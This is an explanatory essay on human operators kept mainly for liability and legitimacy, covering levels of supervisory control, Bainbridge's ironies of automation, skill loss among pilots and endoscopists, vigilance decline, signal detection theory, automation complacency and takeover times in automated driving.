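# Human Operators Kept for Liability and Legitimacy Rather Than Control

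## What does it mean to keep a human operator in name only?

A nominal operator is a person formally in charge of an automated system who has little practical ability to change what the system does. In October 2016, the carmaker Tesla released a promotional video that described a driver in roughly this way. Before showing a Model X driving through Californian streets, the video displayed a caption that read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The caption added that he was not doing anything and that the car was driving itself.

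Tesla had staged the footage, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how it was made when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, he said that the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. The footage was meant to show what Tesla could build, which customers could not yet buy. The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* reports that Elon Musk, the chief executive, oversaw the production, including its caption.

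The caption was wrong about the person as well as the car. In rehearsal, at least, the person supposedly there as a legal formality did real work, and Tesla has warned its customers to keep their hands on the wheel. The opposite error, in which an organisation presents someone as being in control who can do very little, is harder to notice. In both cases we have to ask what the person could have done, and we need some terms to answer that.

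### Supervising a machine

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do or could do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, limits the term to functions that people formerly carried out. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, prefers a broader definition from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. That definition includes tasks that a person could conceivably do, and machines that do only part of a task. It is more useful here because somebody usually remains at the controls when automation is partial.

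The person who remains often exercises supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process while the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Much of the early thinking about it concerned undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that would handle unfamiliar jobs alone. The compromise was to give the arm a modest computer and leave the planning to a person on the surface. Engineers at MIT programmed one such arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box at the press of a button. The operator taught the arm the routine, watched it run, and could take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop".

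An operator like that no longer controls the arm's movements but still makes decisions. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale to describe how many of the decisions the operator keeps. The levels below follow the version that Sheridan and two colleagues gave in 2000. Suppose the arm has to remove one nut from a pipe fitting on the sea bed, and removing the wrong one would open a live pipe.

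- **Level 1.** The computer gives no help. The operator picks the nut and drives the arm.
- **Level 5.** The computer picks a nut, and the arm removes it only if the operator approves.
- **Level 6.** The computer picks a nut and displays its choice. The operator has a limited time, say twenty seconds, to veto it before the arm moves.
- **Level 7.** The arm removes the nut, and the operator then gets a report.
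- **Level 10.** The computer decides everything and the operator has no part in it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although the numbering makes the steps look even. At level 5, usually called human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the job stops if the operator falls asleep. At level 6, usually called human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the arm carries on while the operator sleeps, whether or not it has the right nut. Baum and Laux compare the level 5 operator to a gate that every action has to pass through, and the level 6 operator to a switch that can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own.

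People use the loop phrases much more loosely than that. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, blame a confusion between two kinds of loop. In Sheridan's diagrams, information flows from the sensors, instructions flow back to the motors, and the person is part of that circuit. A colleague who promises to keep someone "in the loop" promises only information, and nobody expects the recipient to act on it. Level 7 meets this everyday sense, because the operator is told about every nut once it is off. Wilson and colleagues think that writers and suppliers exploit the ambiguity, offering "a human in the loop" as reassurance with no evidence that the human affects anything. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. They would drop the metaphor for systems that sort cases rather than move machinery, since nothing there resembles Sheridan's circuit. That may go too far, because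 a loan officer who must approve each refusal is in a different position from one who has a day to reverse it, whatever the difference is called.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with some independence, have made the phrase "human in the loop" even less clear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* finds three older uses of it. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises grave actions. In machine learning, the human's responses help train the model. A user who clicks "allow" may be filling all three roles at once, but not equally well. For example, the user can supply good training data without preventing any harm.

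### Reasons for keeping a person

Policymakers who insist on a human seldom say what the human is for, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop*. The paper lists nine possible reasons, including protecting the dignity of the people a system judges and slowing the machine down. Four reasons matter most for operators who rarely act.

The obvious reason to keep a human operator is safety. A pilot is there to take over if the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive, and a claims reviewer is there to catch the computer's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan state computer system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The comparison is crude, because the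 reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a dreadful figure. But the difference gives some reason to think that even a poor human check can be worth having.

Liability is another reason to keep a human operator. If nobody is in charge, an organisation can blame the algorithm, so a law or contract names a person who will answer for the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that consultancies recommend human oversight of AI partly so that someone can be held accountable. Crootof and colleagues also mention a more cynical purpose, which is to have someone take the blame in place of the organisation or the developer.

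A decision-maker is legitimate when people accept its right to decide, whether or not they like the decision. A prisoner who is denied parole wants reasons, partly to contest them. Many algorithms cannot give satisfying reasons, but a human can. However, a human may make a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons are inaccurate and only rationalise it after the fact.

The last reason is to preserve human jobs. Crootof and colleagues call these "warm body" roles. A labour agreement may fix the size of a crew, or a licensing rule may reserve a signature for members of a profession. These can be good reasons, since a job is worth a great deal to the person who holds it, but they are not evidence that the operator makes the machine safer.

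One person can serve all these purposes at once. Take a doctor who uses diagnostic software that, by its own terms, only presents information for the doctor to weigh. The doctor may catch the software's errors, is liable for malpractice, explains the diagnosis to the patient, and holds the licence that the work requires. Suppose the hospital then cuts the time for each case to forty seconds. The doctor can no longer check much, so the safety purpose is mostly lost, but the other three reasons for keeping the doctor are as strong as before. The doctor has become a nominal operator without anyone having to decide to create one.

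### Responsibility, control and blame

The word "responsible" has several senses, which can make it hard to see when an operator is kept in name only. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was a duty of his post (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it (causal responsibility). Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was of sound enough mind to answer for them (capacity-responsibility). A court then held him responsible for his negligence (liability-responsibility, which can be legal or moral).

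In Hart's story, all the responsibility falls on the captain. Only he disagrees, maintaining that exceptional winter storms were responsible. Boxer notes that this is a proper use of "responsible" in its causal sense, although a storm cannot be held legally liable.

Automation adds causes of the same sort, with people standing some way behind them. Make the captain sober and give the ship a navigation computer. One night the computer, working from a faulty chart, turns the ship towards rocks that the bridge display does not show. Three things that coincided in Hart's version now come apart:

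- **Formal responsibility**, the set of duties that belongs to the post, is still entirely the captain's.
- **Causal control**, the ability to make the outcome different, lay largely with whoever made the chart, designed the display and chose to install them.
- **Blame**, the legal or moral reckoning that other people impose afterwards, could fall on the captain, the shipping company or the supplier.

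Causal control differs slightly from Hart's causal responsibility, which concerns what brought about the loss. Causal control also covers what a person could have done but did not, which is usually what investigators want to know about someone whose job was to watch.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to hold an operator responsible when that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. They add that people also assign responsibility to operators who have no meaningful ability to affect the outcome. Elish uses the term moral crumple zone for a person who absorbs blame for a system over which they had limited control. People notice less often that those who designed, bought or deployed the system may have had more control than the operator and receive none of the blame.

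### Real authority

A person has real authority when they have the information, time, skill, means and permission to change an outcome. Lacking just one of these can make the others useless. The operator of the sea-bed arm at level 6, for example, has a twenty-second veto. If the water is too murky for the camera, the operator cannot tell which nut the computer has picked. If checking the drawing takes two minutes, the veto expires first. Some operators will never have learned to work the arm by hand. The stop button may freeze the display but leave the arm moving, or the company may require a manager's consent before anyone presses it. The organisation chart and the level on the scale are the same in all these cases.

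An operator's authority also varies from one decision to the next. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route, but has no useful part in the braking once it starts. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, they have some authority over the braking too. An operator is therefore nominal with respect to a particular decision, and after an accident the relevant decision is the one that went wrong.

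An operator who seldom acts is not necessarily an operator in name only. A lifeguard may go a whole summer without rescuing anyone and still make the swimmers safer. Baum and Laux argue in causal terms that a supervisor who lets an acceptable result pass has not changed that result, but would have changed what happened if it had been defective. Much of good oversight consists of watching acceptable results pass while being ready to intervene if one is defective.

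Someone who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop, because the system cannot proceed without the click. But Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks without exercising judgment is not overseeing anything, and that a prepared supervisor on the loop may well offer better protection. Requiring approval may therefore not always be the stronger safeguard.

An operator's record of interventions is therefore a poor guide to whether they have real control. A year without an override is what one would expect from a reliable machine and an alert operator, but also from an operator who could not have intervened. Telling the two apart requires some test of what the operator can do when the machine is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation can leave people with the harder work and less practice at it, so an operator who has real authority in the first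 year but rarely intervenes may have much less of it by the tenth.

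## Why does automation leave the operator with the hardest part of the job?

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can specify, and the rest, which usually includes the emergencies, stays with the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the consequences, mainly in process plants, where a computer keeps temperatures and flows steady while someone in a control room watches. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected.

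Her argument starts with the designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also never removes the operator completely. The operator keeps an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could automate, often with little support for doing them. Most of these tasks consist of watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

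### Taking over

An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a chemical reactor by ten degrees smoothly, with a few adjustments. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a computer run the reactor may now control it like a novice. When the temperature starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the reactor is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. They are also likely to be taking over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

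Automation also makes operators worse at diagnosing problems, because people forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves largely by trying things and seeing what happens, and an automated plant gives them few chances to do that. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

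Even an operator with intact skills would lack a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Their mental picture consisted of predictions and plans, which take time to build. An operator who takes over suddenly because of an alarm has to act without them.

Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes a cruise ship case from the author's time as a US accident investigator. The captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into the navigation computer, raised the limit on how sharply it could turn the ship, and left the bridge. The second mate saw the turns getting larger, switched the computer off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings worse, and the ship leaned to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.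 The mate did not know about the settings, so the case probably illustrates missing information more than faded skill.

### Checking a better decision-maker

Bainbridge thought the operator's job would be no easier if it were only to watch and call for help. Vigilance experiments had convinced her that nobody can watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect them, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

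The company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, working faster, considering more variables and applying more exact criteria. The operator cannot redo its calculations in the time available, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer it when the operator and the computer disagree.

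That conclusion is strongest when the person and the machine have the same evidence, and often they do not. An operator who could never calculate the right flow into a tank can still see that the tank is overflowing, and may know that a fitter removed one of the sensors that morning. This operator can catch some of the machine's bad decisions without being the better decision-maker, but cannot certify that its ordinary decisions are right.

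A medical trial suggests that it is hard to use a superior adviser well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that the doctors could not tell when to defer to the model. However, this was a single trial, and the doctors were consulting the model, which is a different job from supervising it.

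### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge argues that what a person can contribute depends heavily on how fast things go wrong. The machine should stop itself if stopping the process is simple and cheap. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down.

Some failures happen within seconds and without warning, so an up-to-date picture of the plant would not help the operator. Her example is a pressurised water nuclear reactor. She concluded that these systems need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and she did not offer a human operator as an alternative. If engineers cannot provide an automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

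When a failure develops at intermediate speed, operators can gain time by using responses practiced until automatic. This requires frequent drills on a realistic simulator and confidence that the drills cover every kind of failure.

Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and they would have to pay for simulators instead. Some operators had evidently reached the same view on their own. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch it to manual control.

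Simulators cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. Trainers can teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems, but written procedures will always have gaps, and the employer relies on the operator to fill them. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

Better displays and alarms help up to a point. Too many flashing red lights confuse people, and an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if the company loses some of the efficiency it bought the computer for.

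Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get practice from their daily work when alarms are frequent, but if the plant almost never needs them, the employer has to pay for that practice separately. It is awkward to ask a finance department for this money when no operator has intervened for years.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

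Bainbridge gave no figures for how much skill people lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tried to measure this loss in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by putting 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, the display that tells a pilot which way to steer, but only two still practised with both switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer's route to refer to.

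The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. With the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities while arriving at the airport. They controlled speed less reliably, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions while climbing away from an abandoned landing.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Nearly all the pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner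 told Inside Science, a news service. Bainbridge said something very similar about control rooms.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did nothing more. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France flight 447 in 2009, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures in such training. Bainbridge had the same worry about simulators.

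These results don't measure skill loss directly, because the pilots hadn't taken the same test before their years with automation. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). That fits the idea that people keep their skills by following along while the computer flies. But the study had only 16 pilots and couldn't separate cause from effect, so mind-wandering could just as well be a sign that a pilot was less careful to begin with.

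### What doctors lose when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors who get used to this help and then work without it. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the clinics introduced the tool with those from the three months after.

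The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

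A before-and-after comparison like this can show that detection fell when the AI arrived, but not that the AI caused the fall, because we do not know how the same doctors would have done in the same months without it. A group of similar clinics with no AI would have helped, but the study had none. The clinics randomly chose which days to use the AI, but that supports a comparison only between days with and without it after the tool arrived, and does not explain why the later period differed from the earlier one.

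Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The clinics with the best detection rates at the start fell furthest, as one would expect if those early rates had been high by chance.

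Detection on the AI days was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues take the overall pattern as a sign that AI had weakened unaided performance, and that trials comparing aided and unaided detection may therefore overstate AI's benefit. But something that lowered detection on every day of the second period, such as the heavier workload, would produce the same pattern. Sánchez calls the result a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

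A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then to 36.3% without it. Some of these seven did only a few examinations in the last period, and once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, their rates before and after the AI were about the same.

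This study also lacks a comparison group and could have missed a small loss of skill. But for the experienced doctors, its confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds of detection as large as the one in the Polish study. The two studies used different AI tools and different measures, so their results do not quite contradict each other. Perhaps doctors first lose the ability to spot small adenomas. For now, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy is weak. The evidence from pilots supports Bainbridge's claim about diagnosis better than her claim about manual skill.

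### Whether anyone has resolved the ironies

Strauch concluded in 2017 that the ironies of automation remained unresolved and would probably stay that way. No designer can promise a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human operator, as Bainbridge also expected, and that operator will still have the problems she described.

Employers have not always tried her remedies. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Training brings in no revenue, so companies tend to provide only what the regulator requires. Meanwhile, designers keep adding functions, and Strauch argues that operators can now qualify on systems they do not fully understand.

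Yet flying had become much safer. Strauch recalls that the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, whereas by 2017 several years could pass without a fatal one. Strauch credits more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, and automatic warnings of nearby terrain and aircraft. Bainbridge's ironies are therefore best understood as drawbacks of automation that its benefits may well outweigh, not as a reason to think people would be safer without it.

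Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the central problem as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less able its overseers are to notice trouble and take over. Endsley adds five ironies for AI. One, that AI is not very intelligent, described the chatbots of early 2023 and is less true now. The other four get worse as AI improves.

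A system that keeps learning can change in ways its user doesn't know about. People are also poor judges of their own awareness, so they may not know when to pay closer attention. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% said it had made them more complacent. Fluent language hides the cues people use to decide how far to trust a claim, such as where it came from. And someone who sees the AI's recommendation first tends to look for evidence related to it. That makes their judgement less independent of the machine's, and independent judgement is the only thing that might make Bainbridge's impossible monitoring task possible.

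Endsley's remedies include AI that shows its limits and confidence, refresher training whenever the system changes, and testing the person and the AI together before anyone relies on them. Endsley concedes that explanations are of limited use to someone who has to decide in real time.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that, since the 1950s, human factors research has compared people with machines, found them variable, and treated that variability as a fault for training, procedures, design and automation to correct. They consider it an "indispensable asset" because designers work from an imagined version of the job, and the system functions because people adapt to the real one. In one hospital, anaesthetic teams had to rearrange a new monitoring display before every heart operation to make it usable, and did this so routinely that they called the result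 the normal screen.

This is a fair correction to anyone who counts only operators' errors, since nobody reports the accidents that operators prevent by improvising. But Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how often improvisation helps or harms, and the cruise ship's second mate was improvising too. Their own example of the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that the result depends on whether operators understand the machine. Pilots did not know that the aircraft had software that could push its nose down, so the crews in two fatal crashes had to adapt to behaviour nobody had explained to them.

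## How well can a person who only watches a machine notice a failure and take over?

To take over from a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and reaches a stretch where roadworkers have painted new lane markings beside the old ones. The driver has to see that the car is drifting, realise that it is following the old lines, choose between steering and braking, and get their hands and feet to the controls. A driver who fails at any step ends up in the wrong lane. If the driver had an 80% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, they would complete all four only 41% of the time.

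Researchers have mostly studied noticing a failure and taking over separately. Psychologists who study attention measure noticing. Driving researchers usually have the car warn the driver and then time the response, so a fast response in their experiments is weak evidence of how well people handle a failure that comes without a warning.

### Watching for rare signals

In the Second World War, airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were extensively trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a US National Academies book. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his 1948 clock test, a pointer moved around a clock-like face in single steps and occasionally took a double step, which the participant had to report. Noyes writes in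 a short history of this work that people detected fewer double steps as time passed and took longer to respond to them. Psychologists call the fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

People reliably detect a smaller share of signals the longer they watch, but the share does not collapse. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, presents results from three laboratories in which people watched for about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to a little above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events was therefore too strict. People still catch enough signals after half an hour to be useful as an extra safeguard, but the number they miss is alarming if they are the only one.

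Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break and feedback on performance each helped prevent the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive, the cheapest measure for an employer, had no effect.

### Hits, false alarms and needless stops

Since the 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to try to explain why people miss signals, which a count of misses does not explain. The theory treats noticing as a decision made on uncertain evidence. For an inspector who watches a machine sort parts and can stop any that look faulty, stopping a faulty part is a hit and stopping a good one is a false alarm.

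The theory assumes that every part gives the inspector some impression of faultiness. Faulty parts give a stronger impression on average, but some sound parts seem more faulty than some faulty ones. Sensitivity is how far apart the impressions from faulty and sound parts are, and it depends on factors such as eyesight, training and display quality. The response criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the inspector acts. Two inspectors with the same sensitivity can behave very differently if one needs to be nearly certain before acting.

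Both quantities follow from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard normal curve. An inspector with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. That is a fairly easy discrimination, since some researchers recommend laboratory tasks with a *d′* between 1 and 2.

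Now suppose that one part in 1,000 is faulty. Over 100,000 parts, this good inspector produces the following results.

| | Faulty parts | Good parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector stops the part | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Inspector lets it pass | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |

Only 80 of the inspector's 5,075 stops are justified, or about 1.6%. Good parts are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false stops than there are real faults.

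The inspector stops the line, someone checks the part, and it is fine. The same thing happens the next day, and colleagues start to sigh. The natural response is to wait for stronger evidence before stopping the line again. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Craig analysed 30 published experiments and found strong support for the idea that people begin a watch by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer until their reports are about as frequent as the signals.

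If our inspector did this with unchanged sensitivity, they would stop 100 parts in 100,000 instead of 5,075. About 25 of the stopped parts would be faulty, and 75 faulty parts would get through. The inspector's hit rate would fall from 80% to about 25%, yet a manager who looked only at the stops would see a great improvement, because about a quarter of them would now be justified.

This can be rational. When a suspicion has a 1.6% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than about 62 needless stops. That is probably true of a reactor valve but not of a scratched spoon. But the person watching experiences every needless stop, while the harm from a missed fault may fall on someone they never meet.

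### Why attention fades

Growing caution cannot explain everything, and psychologists have proposed other accounts. In the underload account, watching is so monotonous that people become less alert. In the depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. In a third account, people's minds wander to something more interesting. Each account suggests a different remedy. An underloaded operator would need more to do, a depleted one would need rest, and one whose mind wanders would need something to bring their thoughts back.

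Signal detection theory offered a way to test these explanations. If attention runs down, sensitivity should fall, and most in demanding tasks. Parasuraman found in 1979 that it fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, which seemed to support the idea that attention runs down.

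Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. People who become more cautious should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall, which looks like lost sensitivity. The researchers asked people to watch for the names of four-legged animals and, for some participants, mixed in the names of other animals to tempt them into errors. When they compared only the targets with these tempting words, caution still increased over time but sensitivity did not fall.

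While a person's mind is wandering, they make neither hits nor false alarms. In a simple calculation, this can look like a mixture of caution and lower sensitivity. In 2022, researchers reanalysed a large set of vigilance data with a method that could separate out such lapses, and they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results, which seems right. Sleep loss and alcohol speed up the decline in vigilance, while stimulants and interruptions slow it down, so alertness must matter too. Boredom with a job is not the full explanation, because the performance of jumping spiders watching for targets also fell, from 57% to 40% in about twelve minutes, and caffeine reduced the decline in them as well.

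### When the machine usually gets it right

Mackworth's participants looked for signals themselves, whereas the operator of an automated system usually has other work and watches a machine that automatically monitors for them. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked well. The classic demonstration is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993).

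Their 40 participants flew a simple computer simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick and managing fuel by hand while the computer monitored the aircraft's systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 people. Four gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. Normally the computer showed a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told all the participants that the automation was imperfect and needed their supervision.

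For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels. After about 40 minutes, people in the variable group were catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed. People in the constant group caught a low share for as long as the automation was on. When the researchers switched it off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

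When the computer's performance was constant, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. The experiment therefore shows that people stop checking a machine whose behaviour never changes, even when it performs badly, rather than that more reliable machines make people more complacent.

In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also gave people the monitoring task alone. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that participants who also had to manage the joystick and the fuel could see the faults but had moved their attention to those other tasks. An employer who gives an idle supervisor paperwork may create the same conditions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices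 and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

These sessions lasted two hours in total, and even the more reliable computer failed twice every ten minutes, which is far too often for a commercial autopilot. A real operator may wait months for a failure, and laboratory experiments cannot easily reproduce that wait.

Other experiments vary how much the machine does instead of how often it errs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, led by Onnasch. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better on routine work and people's workload fell. But the higher the degree of automation, the worse performance was when the automation failed, and the less aware people were of what was going on. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because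 taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation (from −1 to +1) of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found a decline. The decline seemed worst where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, although few experiments compared the two.

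In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. They have also questioned the meta-analysis's method of ranking conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in the nuclear study was in the plant, where a valve would not close, and that the computer helping the operators kept working. A working assistant would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. The reply is a convincing defence, but it does not show that the effect holds in complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question and that the meta-analysis had few real operators in it.

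### From hands on the wheel to understanding the road

Takeover time is the time from a request or need to take control until the person is controlling the system. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators and five in real cars. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

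Takeover times depended heavily on the circumstances. Within experiments, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, which is a concern for anyone whose first takeover will be on a real road. They were slower when they had more time. In the experiment with the longest average, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they probably saw no reason to hurry. A long takeover time can therefore mean either that a driver couldn't respond sooner or that they didn't need to.

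Unhurried handovers still matter because they would be routine in a car that drives itself on motorways and returns control at the exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the car until it prompted them to take over. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated cars were travelling at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

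| Time | What it represents | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 s | Average delay from holding a device | 42 m |
| 1.9 s | Fastest unhurried handover | 59 m |
| 2.72 s | Mean of the averages in 129 experiments | 85 m |
| 7 s | A warning time used in some experiments | 219 m |
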